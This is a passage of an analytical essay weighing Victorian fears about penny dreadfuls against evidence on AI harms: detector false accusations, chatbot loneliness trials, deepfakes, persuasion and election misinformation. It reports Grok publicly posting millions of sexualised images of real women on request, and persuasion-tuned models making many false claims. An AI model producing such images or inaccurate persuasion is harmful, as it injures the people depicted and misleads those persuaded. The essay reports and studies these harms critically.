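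Newer detectors are much better on ordinary text, but even with an error rate below one per cent, a large share of their accusations can be false if few of the books they check are AI-generated. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of AI manuscripts and wrongly flags one human manuscript in 200, and a publisher runs 10,000 submissions through it. If 2,000 of them are AI-generated, the detector will flag 1,900 of those and 40 human ones, so nearly every accusation will be correct. If only 100 are AI-generated, it will flag 95 of those and about 50 human ones, so about a third of the accused authors will have done nothing wrong.

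Strangers who scan prize-winning books and post only the alarming results add to the risk of false accusations, because nobody sees how many books passed. But random errors are unlikely to make an entire novel look generated. A whole-book error would be more plausible if the detector misclassified the writer's normal style, because it would then repeat the mistake on every page.

Some of Orélien's defenders argued that Pangram was reacting to his creolised French. Thomas (2026), in *Did AI write the French book of the year?*, reports that a blogger used Pangram to check twenty pieces Orélien had written between 2010 and 2017. It classified fourteen as fully human, six as mixed and none as AI-generated. This is some evidence against the idea that his French alone explains a score of 100 per cent. But no chatbot could have contributed to any of the twenty pieces, so the six mixed results were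 errors, and a 30 per cent error rate on his prose is a reason to doubt the program's reliability.

Academics have run similar tests on their own work. Zeale's *Writers, academics say AI tools are flagging their decades-old work* cites Paul Spicker, a professor of social policy, whose first article, published 45 years earlier, scored 77 per cent AI. The epidemiologist Devi Sridhar reported scores as high as 90 per cent for her older work and suspected that AI companies had trained models on it. Friedman thinks this explanation reflects a misunderstanding of the technology, since few living authors have written enough to influence a model's ordinary style. People rarely share a detector's correct results, so these examples don't show how often detectors are wrong.

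In *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, a US authors' organisation, urges publishers never to cancel a contract solely because of an accusation or a detector result, and argues that doing so would be a material breach. David Shelley, the chief executive of Hachette Book Group, has opposed scanning submissions. According to the industry website The New Publishing Standard, he told a trade fair that it would create "a very different sort of atmosphere between authors and publishers". If publishers don't scan, however, outsiders may do so after publication, as happened with *Shy Girl*.

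### Alarm from inside the companies

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) apply Cohen's ideas to AI and argue that it has produced an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's version, politicians and editors condemn a marginal group. With AI, Luccioni and LaCroix say, the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from executives, chief scientists and investors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of the software those companies sell.

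Luccioni, who studies the environmental impact of AI, and LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, think AI companies gain from the alarm in several ways. A firm that warns its product could destroy civilisation is also claiming that the product is powerful, which attracts investors. Strict licensing rules may suit large laboratories because smaller competitors would struggle to meet them. And people arguing about a future superintelligence pay less attention to power stations, working conditions and the copying of books.

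People use the vague term "AI" for a small program that reads medical scans, for ChatGPT and for machines that do not yet exist, so fear of one can spread to another. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that protesters who treat AI as a single independent force end up repeating the companies' own advertising.

The argument identifies a real incentive, but plenty of people without that incentive have issued the same warnings. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, is an academic in Montreal. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge in their introduction that some of the field's most revered researchers consider AI an existential risk and that thousands of people have signed letters calling for a pause. Those researchers' arguments would need an answer even if company executives said nothing.

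Staff have also said things that their employers might have preferred to keep quiet. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. The report is at least evidence that some of the fear is sincere, though sincere people can be mistaken. Luccioni and LaCroix could rightly reply that a rumour about a model too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity, but halting training would cost the companies a lot of money.

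Luccioni and LaCroix also assume that the outrage far exceeds the harm, but Garland's point about feared events applies, since nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. Knowing whether a company profits from a warning helps explain why the company issued it, but provides very little evidence about whether the danger exists.

The inversion fits fiction less well. Novelists and readers, not AI companies, started the campaign against generated novels. The companies would rather people bought the tools that write them. A smaller version of the inversion appears in the *Shy Girl* affair, where the first measurement came from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Its results may be right, but each scandal also advertises its product.

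### Two kinds of enemy

OpenAI and Google can hire lawyers, publish replies and lobby the politicians who criticise them, so they are hardly the soft targets Cohen had in mind. Authors have nevertheless forced one AI company, Anthropic, to pay a $1.5 billion settlement over its use of their books, according to Publishers Weekly. But Anthropic had years to defend itself, and it stayed in business.

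Accused writers have had far less time. Ballard lost two editions almost as soon as the *Times* asked about her book, and Falade's agents withdrew his manuscript before any tribunal had considered his drafts. Luccioni and LaCroix write that such accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and on beginners with no recognisable style to point to. Radical Books Collective, an international group that runs book clubs and podcasts, described the cases of Falade, Orélien and others as part of a pattern of targeting Black authors.

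A handful of famous cases cannot establish a rate. That would require knowing how many books by white authors people had scanned, how many the detector flagged and what publishers then did. The risk is still plausible, given what Liang and colleagues found about second-language writers. In several of the cases, the accused also had no long publishing record in English or French to weigh against the detector's score.

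The third expectation partly fails for AI companies, which are too strong to make easy folk devils, but it fits individual writers rather well. Consensus in Cohen's sense is harder to find, because people must agree about what the evil is and who is responsible as well as dislike the technology. There is some evidence of shared dislike. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99 per cent of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85 per cent refused to use it at all, and opposition to data centres in the United States has come from both main parties.

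shado's *A machine-shaped author*, an essay on Ballard's novel, moves on to fascist cultural policy, propaganda videos and the bombing of Iran, an example of the conviction that "it's not only this". By contrast, peterrex1's *Is It Good?* calls the reaction hysteria and argues that critics are really objecting to where the writing came from, since its quality would be the same whoever or whatever produced it. Judging a paragraph by its quality alone is reasonable, but it doesn't account for lost income, as with the novelist who lost the translation work that paid the rent.

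Even a single publisher can take several positions. Hachette tells authors that it uses AI for tasks it considers "operational", including short marketing texts, and admits that the line between these and creative work can be difficult to draw. It dropped Ballard in March 2026. In July, it joined two other publishers and the novelist Scott Turow in suing Google over the training of its Gemini models (Katz, 2026, *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*).

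## Whether penny dreadfuls caused crime

In January 1876 an errand boy named Alfred Saunders was charged before the Hampstead magistrates with stealing £7 4s from his father. According to Banham, he had spent it on expensive meals, a toy pistol, a lantern, a cigar holder and a collection of boys' papers, including *Boys of England*. His grandmother had burned an earlier collection. Saunders admitted taking the £7 but not the four shillings, which his father had held back from his wages to buy him clothes. The magistrates sent him to an industrial school, a boarding school for neglected and delinquent children, for three years.

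Most of the evidence against penny dreadfuls consisted of stories like this, and hardly anyone collected figures. This makes it hard to test the fourth expectation, that concern will exceed harm, because the concern is well documented but the harm is much harder to establish.

### What boys said in court

Finding serials on a thief does not show that they made him steal. Saunders bought at least some of his papers with the stolen money, so they were part of what he wanted it for. But they can't have been the main thing, since the £7 he stole would have bought 1,680 penny numbers. George Pascall, the fourteen-year-old whom police caught in 1868 with *Tales of Highwaymen*, had hidden two of his employer's sacks under his waistcoat. He probably did not learn to do that from stories about highwaymen.

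Confessions can be weaker evidence than they seem. James Greenwood wrote in 1873 about a boy of thirteen who had stolen a school inkwell to pay for his serials. The boy told him that taking a pennyworth seemed "a mere nothing" beside the jewel robberies that a hero called Tyburn Dick committed every night. A boy might also steal to buy sweets or tobacco, so stealing to pay for serials doesn't show that their content encouraged theft. Only his remark about Tyburn Dick is evidence of that, and he made it to a journalist who was looking for such remarks.

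Boys on trial had an even better reason to blame their reading, because a magistrate who already disapproved of the serials might go easier on a boy who said they had led him astray. George Constable, who was tried with an older boy, Joseph Bennett, for stealing £5 10s, said he had "been tempted to do this by reading the tales", meaning an 1872 reissue of *Tales of Highwaymen*. Banham reports that Bennett had in fact threatened him into taking part. The historian Patrick Dunae argued in a 1979 article that many boys used this excuse, and Banham notes that some Victorians suspected the same, including Greenwood, whose own articles depended on what such boys told him.

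Murders attracted bolder claims. In November 1888, according to Hansard, the MP for Stockport asked the Home Secretary to suppress the "thieves' literature" that had "led to the Tunbridge Wells murder and so many other crimes". Two teenagers, William Gower and Charles Dobell, were awaiting trial for that murder. The *Saturday Review*, quoted by Tsuchiya, thought the connection obvious in their case and in scores of others who were "first reading penny dreadfuls, and then committing crimes or playing at them", so it counted even pretend crimes as evidence.

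In 1886 Edward Salmon, a journalist who wrote about children's reading, repeated several newspaper stories, including one about a boy who stole a horse and rode it bareback through Clapham in imitation of Ned Kelly. Kelly was a real Australian outlaw, and newspapers had reported his capture and execution six years earlier, so the boy could have learned about him without reading a serial. The same difficulty arises in the Coombes case.

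### Errand boys before the serials

The best-known answer to this came from Thomas Wright, an engineering worker who wrote about working-class life. In an 1881 article for the *Contemporary Review*, which The Victorian Web quotes, he pointed out that "there were robberies by errand boys when penny dreadfuls were not". He expected the robberies to continue if the serials disappeared, and added that boys who never read them sometimes robbed tills too. Wright did not admire cheap fiction and complained that the schools had taught people to read without teaching them to choose, which makes him a more persuasive witness than a publisher would have been.

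Wright was correct that juvenile crime was a problem before the penny serials appeared. *Extra! Extra! Read All About It! Penny Dreadfuls Linked To Juvenile Delinquency!* (Thompson-Butler, 2022) dates a sharp increase in recorded juvenile crime to 1807 onwards, and the first known use of the term "juvenile delinquency" to 1816. A thesis, *Histories and Historiographies of Juvenile Delinquency in Nineteenth-Century England*, reports that the number of juveniles tried at the Old Bailey roughly quadrupled between the 1790s and the early 1820s. All of this happened before Edward Lloyd published his first penny blood. Wright's argument shows that boys did not need serials to steal, but it cannot rule out that the serials tempted some additional boys, because that would require knowing how many would have stolen without them.

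Other critics of the serials also had doubts about the link with crime. Alexander Strahan, an evangelical publisher, guessed in 1875 that they drove only one shop-boy reader in ten thousand to robbery or worse. Hugh Chisholm, writing in 1895 about how to counteract the penny dreadful, said the extent of its influence on crime "must remain uncertain". In the same year a subscriber to the *Publishers' Circular* claimed to have read every book brought to public notice by a case of boyish depravity and found no incentive to matricide, dishonesty or vice in any of them.

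W. D. Morrison, who met young offenders as a chaplain at Wandsworth Prison, thought juvenile crime was increasing across the civilised world. He signed the preface to his book *Juvenile Offenders* in 1896, a year after the Coombes trial. The book has separate chapters on the effects of sex, age, physical health, mental condition, parents and poverty, but none on reading. Morrison traced juvenile crime to children growing up in "moral and material wretchedness".

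### Counting young offenders

Official figures appear to contradict Morrison's view that juvenile crime was rising. Hansard records that in the early 1890s the Home Secretary, Henry Matthews, gave the Commons these totals for children under sixteen sent to prison.

| Year | Under 12 | 12 to 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1,467 | 7,510 | 8,977 |
| Year to March 1879 | 720 | 6,090 | 6,810 |
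| 1890 | 253 | 4,113 | 4,366 |

The total fell by half in nineteen years while the population grew by more than a quarter. *Boys of England* and its rivals did well in the same period. If the serials had been turning large numbers of boys into criminals, one might have expected more boys to be sent to prison.

But Matthews credited the fall to an Act of 1879 that let magistrates order a whipping for more offences, and to a Home Office campaign against imprisoning children, rather than to boys becoming more honest. About half of the fall happened before the Act was passed, so the Act cannot explain all of it. Reformatories, residential schools for convicted children, may explain some of the rest. Under the *Youthful Offenders Act 1854*, a child had to spend at least fourteen days in prison before going to one. By 1898, according to figures an MP quoted in Hansard (1900), 801 of the 1,017 boys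 sent to reformatories had not gone to prison first.

The prison totals also included very minor offenders. Matthews told the House that magistrates at Hastings felt obliged to imprison boys for stealing fruit, because the law gave them no suitable alternative. The number of under-sixteens received in prison dropped to 37 in 1912, after the Children Act of 1908 had almost ended imprisonment at this age. The drop therefore does not show that boys had almost stopped stealing. Hansard (1914) records that an MP had taken the 1912 figure to be 112, because the published table also counted adults tried alongside juveniles.

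Court figures have the opposite problem, since a change in procedure could make crime seem to rise. In 1855 Parliament moved most minor offences from the higher courts to petty sessions, where local magistrates sat without a jury. Prosecuting someone there was quicker and much cheaper, and Thompson-Butler writes that the authorities encouraged victims to do it. Suppose boys in one county commit 1,000 thefts in the year before such a change and 1,000 in the year after. If victims take 100 of these to court in the first year and 200 in the second, recorded juvenile crime doubles although the number of thefts is the same. Local newspapers regularly reported on petty sessions and gave prominence to sensational cases involving women and children, so readers would also have heard about more cases.

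Milder punishment may also have encouraged prosecutions. Warwickshire County Council reports that the Warwick Quarter Sessions sentenced a fifteen-year-old, William Norbury, to seven years' transportation in 1850. A shopkeeper who would not risk that sentence for a boy might have been willing to prosecute if the likely punishment was a few weeks in a local gaol.

Thompson-Butler concludes that the 1855 transfer of cases created the impression of a crime wave, and that what boys read had nothing to do with it. The transfer probably contributed, but it came several years before publishers began producing serials for boys, and an Act of 1850 had already widened magistrates' powers over juveniles. A single change in the rules should raise the count only once, so it is a plausible explanation for worry in the late 1850s but a poor one for worry in 1895.

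Literacy was meanwhile rising, which some people found alarming in itself. In 1875 the *Daily News* regretted that the nation had taught boys to read, only for decent lads to be "suddenly seized with a rage for creeping through holes in walls". According to figures from Andrew King, quoted by Perlego, 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women were literate in 1800, rising to 81 and 73 per cent by 1871. By 1900 about 97 per cent of brides and grooms in England and Wales could sign the marriage register. Signing is a crude test of reading, but since most of those couples had left school a decade or more earlier, children had probably reached that level by the 1880s.

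The MP who gave the reformatory figures thought education had helped to reduce the prison population, and most historians Banham cites believe that juvenile crime fell in the late Victorian period. But concluding that reading kept boys honest would be no sounder than the inference the *Daily News* drew, because literacy and crime could move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons.

### A convenient thing to blame

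Springhall offers one explanation for why people found such poor evidence convincing. In *Youth, Popular Culture and Moral Panics*, he follows the same accusation from the penny theatres to gangster films, horror comics and computer games. In a passage that Banham quotes, he argues that Victorian reporters, magistrates and policemen preferred "a convenient cultural scapegoat" to more fundamental social and economic explanations. Dunae had reached a similar conclusion.

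The argument explains why the belief was attractive, but it doesn't show that the belief was false. It also fits some critics better than others. Greenwood blamed the serials, but in *The Seven Curses of London* he also insisted that a poor boy was by nature no more prone to temptation than a genteel one, and that "outward circumstances press and hamper him so unfairly".

### What readers asked the editor

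The letters page of *Boys of England* gives a different picture of the readers. Brett usually printed only his answers, but Banham worked out most of the questions from them. Boys wanted to know the minimum height and chest measurement for the Navy, and whether their handwriting was good enough for an office job. They asked about apprenticeships, emigration to America, feeding pets and getting rid of greenfly. One wanted advice on subjects for his mutual improvement society, a club where working people debated and studied together. In 1870 an opium addict asked how to give up the drug, and a man of twenty-four who had lost his right arm asked how to get an education.

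The letter writers evidently wanted to get on in the world. But the letters are a biased sample, since a boy planning a crime was unlikely to ask Brett for advice, and Brett chose what to print. *Boys of England* was also more respectable than the crime serials. The letters are good evidence that many readers had ordinary ambitions, but they can't rule out a bad influence on a few.

Readers' memoirs are biased in a similar way, because men whose lives had gone badly were less likely to publish their recollections. R. A. H. Goodyear, who later wrote boys' stories, declared that his childhood reading "did me no vestige of harm at any time". Havelock Ellis, later a well-known writer on the psychology of sex, remembered *Boys of England* as a kind of fever and kept reading it after his mother had forbidden it.

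### The comparison nobody made

Critics needed to know how many honest boys read the serials to show that they were connected with crime. A reader in Coventry told Brett that 84 of the 100 people at his factory bought *Boys of England*. He was an enthusiast and may have exaggerated, but if the figure was even roughly right, police searching any group of young factory workers would have found plenty of boys' papers.

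Suppose 70 per cent of all boys read the serials, and 70 out of 100 arrested boys read them too. Most of the arrested boys a magistrate met would be readers, yet they would be no more likely to read the serials than boys in general. Statisticians measure this with an odds ratio, which here is the odds that an arrested boy is a reader divided by the odds that any boy is. Both are 70 to 30, so the ratio is 1 and there is no association.

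If 85 of the 100 arrested boys were readers, the ratio would be (85/15) ÷ (70/30), or about 2.4. Poverty alone could produce that association. If half of all boys were poor, and 85 per cent of poor boys read the serials compared with 55 per cent of the others, the overall figure would still be 70 per cent. If the police arrested only poor boys, 85 of every 100 arrested would be readers, even if reading had no effect on who stole. Age could have the same effect, since a fourteen-year-old with a job had his own money to spend and was more likely than a seven-year-old to be left alone with his employer's till.

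The nearest thing to a survey was a questionnaire that Charles Welsh sent to schools in 1884. He received about 2,000 replies, which Salmon later published. Asked for their favourite paper or magazine, 404 boys chose the *Boy's Own Paper*, which the Religious Tract Society published, and six chose *Boys of England*. None named a true penny dreadful. Banham points out that the pupils answered under their schoolmasters' supervision, and that most of those over fourteen must have come from well-off families, since working-class boys had usually left school by then. Because schoolboys had a reason to hide their taste for dreadfuls and boys in court had a reason to confess to it, comparing the two groups would have shown a very strong association between reading dreadfuls and crime, even if both had been reading exactly the same things.

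The Victorians therefore had no means of detecting a small effect, and the fall in the prison figures doesn't exclude one. If half a million boys read the serials, Strahan's guess of one in ten thousand would mean that fifty of them turned to robbery or worse. Changes in sentencing alone could move the annual prison total by far more than that. To find those fifty, somebody would have had to ask many thousands of boys what they read before any got into trouble, and then track them for years. Fifty such crimes would have done real harm to the victims, but they would have fallen far short of the "plague" that Greenwood described in 1874, and he never produced evidence of even that many.

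## What AI media can do that print could not, and the harm measured so far

Psychologists have started long-term studies of chatbot use, which nobody did for penny serials. Some studies randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or do something else, so that the groups are alike at the start. The fourth expectation, that concern will exceed harm, is therefore easier to test now than in 1895, although the answer differs from one capability to another.

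### A story that answers back

Readers could not change the words of a penny serial, but a chatbot writes each reply after the user's message arrives, so two people who start with the same character soon have different stories. Before each reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, a description of any character it should play and often notes saved from earlier sessions. This text makes up most of the model's memory. The model then produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time.

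Jerrentrup and Villalba (2025), in *When a Dialog becomes a Monologue*, discuss what might happen if people read mainly fiction made for themselves. They mention Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which led to copycat suicides and bans. Critics could read *Werther* and argue about it, but a story that someone generates at home may never have another reader. So far the practice appears to be rare. In June 2025 the same researchers surveyed 65 students at a German university for *To Prompt or Not to Prompt* (2026). A third knew that they could generate personalised fiction, and about half of those would consider it, but none had tried.

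Companion chatbots are far more popular. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, though *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives the number as 15,925. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with AI companions must have had human friends too.

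### A few weeks with a chatbot

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the state of their relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had affected their social lives more, but this was their own impression, and how human they found the chatbot was not randomly assigned.

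UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a person and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' moods, but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. The researchers stressed that the trial had not shown that chatbots do harm, and suggested that people with fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated elderly adults, might benefit more.

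OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial with GPT-4o, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. They first reported small differences between these conditions, but in the abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they wrote that they had detected no significant effects.

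People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation that newspapers could easily present as a randomised result. Someone having a bad month might well talk for longer. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

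The most informative trial varied how friendly the chatbot was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B. Language models represent text internally as lists of numbers. The researchers identified a pattern in these numbers that went with warm, personal, relationship-seeking replies, and added or subtracted varying amounts of it to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to effusive. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with briefly every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

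At first, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People felt sadder when conversations with the friendly versions ended, and this sadness increased mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. The moderately friendly version produced the strongest attachment, while the most effusive one put some people off.

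The friendly versions had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who had discussed emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who had discussed British government policy, a difference too small to notice in someone you know.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. They found it in 23 per cent of participants, and calculated that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern. This is a warning sign, but it comes from ratings of sadness and enjoyment, so it does not mean that one user in 23 became addicted.

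### Which comes first?

These trials lasted a month at most, and participants in the OpenAI trial averaged little more than five minutes a day. Sewell Setzer's conversations on Character.AI went on for months. Longer studies are closer to his experience, but they follow people who chose to use a chatbot, so they face the old difficulty of telling whether chatbot use is a cause of harm or a symptom.

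In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that the findings cannot show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI use made them lonelier. A third factor might explain both, just as poverty could explain both reading serials and being arrested.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to test whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they report that greater chatbot use predicted greater loneliness later when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.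 Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and advised against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

In a study that ran from September 2024 to May 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026). Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so at the end, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with other people in person. The estimated effect was tiny. Through this pathway, a user one standard deviation above average in initial intensity would end up about 0.03 of a standard deviation lower in wellbeing.

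Even that estimate assumes that chatbot use came first. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so it could not show whether the app had drawn users away from friends or whether they had become depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not return. A separate survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality and number of friends were among the factors that mattered.

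Taken together, the studies give little support to either the fear that chatbots are making the typical user lonely or the advertising claim that they cure loneliness.

### Harm too rare for a trial

The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths concern a harm much rarer than a small change in average loneliness, and trials of this size are nearly useless for detecting it. If none of *n* people in a study suffers some harm, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 2,000 people in which nobody came to serious harm would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 per cent, which among 800 million users would be 1.2 million people. Researchers also have a duty to monitor their participants, as Kirk and colleagues did throughout, which makes serious harm less likely in a trial than in unsupervised use.

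OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sam Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though the groups overlap.

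The first of these numbers does not measure harm, though many headlines treated it as if it did. Many suicidal people also call telephone helplines, and their calls are not evidence that the helplines made them suicidal. American government surveys find that about one adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will constantly have such people among them. OpenAI added that its detection methods produce some false alarms, and that the clinicians who judged its models' replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

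If ChatGPT responded well to 99 per cent of those 1.2 million people, 12,000 would still get a bad response every week. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people such responses have injured or how many lives good ones have saved. Without such estimates, one cannot say that concern exceeds the harm for this small group of vulnerable users, and the court cases give serious grounds for investigating that harm.

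### Pictures of real people

Victorian papers printed pictures of real people, such as Robert Coombes in the *Illustrated Police News*. But an engraver had to cut the block, a publisher had to print the picture, and every buyer could see that it was a drawing. With an image model, a user can supply an ordinary photograph and a typed instruction, and the model generates a new image that follows the instruction while preserving the face. The result often passes for a photograph.

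Making and sharing a sexual deepfake injures the person depicted, whether or not anyone who sees it then acts on it. The case against penny dreadfuls, by contrast, depended on a theory that boys imitated what they read.

The largest recorded burst of such images came from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around New Year 2026, users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and it would post the result publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them, or 41 per cent, were probably sexualised images of women.

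The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, produced a higher figure. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated over eleven days. It scaled up the results to estimate that about 3 million were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children. The figure for children must have come from about a hundred pictures in the sample, so chance alone could have moved it up or down by roughly a fifth.

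The definition of a sexualised image matters more here than the sampling. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, the researchers counted pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or sexual positions. Elon Musk, who owns X, had reposted a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and an image like that would have counted. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the organisation did not look at the original photographs or the users' instructions, and did not determine who had consented, so the total is not a count of victims. Still, if only one in ten of the images in the newspaper's lower estimate showed a real woman who had not agreed to it, Grok published 180,000 such images in nine days.

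Surveys give a better idea of how many people this happens to. In 2023 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, reported in 2025 that about one in seventeen of the teenagers and young adults it surveyed said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them. Both surveys predate the Grok episode. They could also undercount victims, since a person may never learn that such a picture exists.

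Alarm about sexual deepfakes is therefore roughly in line with the evidence, and was probably too low for much of the past decade. Deeptrace, a Dutch security company, reported in 2019 that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic, but politicians at the time talked mostly about faked speeches.

### Winning an argument

A chatbot can prompt readers for their objections and respond to them, which was not possible in printed serials with moral lessons, such as those about poverty in *The Wild Boys of London*.

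In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much conversations with AI change political opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive model in ordinary use, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

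Using personal information about each voter added less than one point to a chatbot's persuasive effect, although many people had feared that chatbots would win voters over this way. Extra training that rewarded persuasive replies raised the effect by up to 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. The most effective instruction was to fill replies with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combination of methods, which moved opinions by almost 16 points, about 30 per cent of the factual claims were wrong.

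Chatbots have smaller effects in real elections, at least when voters already know the candidates. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

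Participants in such experiments are paid to sit through a political argument that most would avoid at home. The experiments also measure what participants say about a candidate, and a voter can become 4 points warmer towards Harris and still vote for Trump. AI persuasion can also be beneficial. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, GPT-4 Turbo argued with people who believed in conspiracy theories and reduced their confidence in those theories by about 20 per cent on average. The reduction lasted at least two months.

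Tests give good grounds for the concern that chatbots can change people's minds. The same concern about penny fiction was less well founded, since nobody attempted such a test. It is much less certain whether chatbots are already changing minds on a scale that matters politically.

### Telling real from generated

AI-generated voices and pictures can pass for recordings, and generated text can pass for a person typing. Readers of penny dreadfuls did not mistake the stories for recordings of real crimes. People are poor at spotting both kinds of AI imitation. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on deepfakes in a 2024 review and found that people detected them with an average accuracy of about 55 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing.

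That average includes some old and clumsy fakes. In a 2025 experiment by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged cloned voices to be human 58 per cent of the time and real human voices 62 per cent of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested text conversation in the same year. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then decided which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to act as a particular sort of young person, judges picked it over the real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 per cent of the time.

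AI-generated media does harm when somebody uses its resemblance to the real thing to deceive. Failing to notice that something is generated does not necessarily hurt anyone. Almost all the listeners in Deezer's survey failed to tell AI-generated songs from a human recording, and they were no worse off. But in early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, who looked and sounded like colleagues, were all fakes. Criminals had impersonated executives by email for years, but AI made seeing the person's face an unreliable check. The concern has a sound basis, but there is no reliable figure for the harm because fraud totals seldom separate cases that depended on a fake voice or face from those that would have worked anyway.

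### The deepfake elections of 2024

Fears about AI-generated misinformation in the 2024 elections went far beyond what happened. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years, and linked it to AI and to elections in which nearly three billion people would vote. That same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Commentators expected many more such fakes before the November election.

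Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London later identified only 27 AI-generated items that spread widely during the British, French and European elections that summer, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

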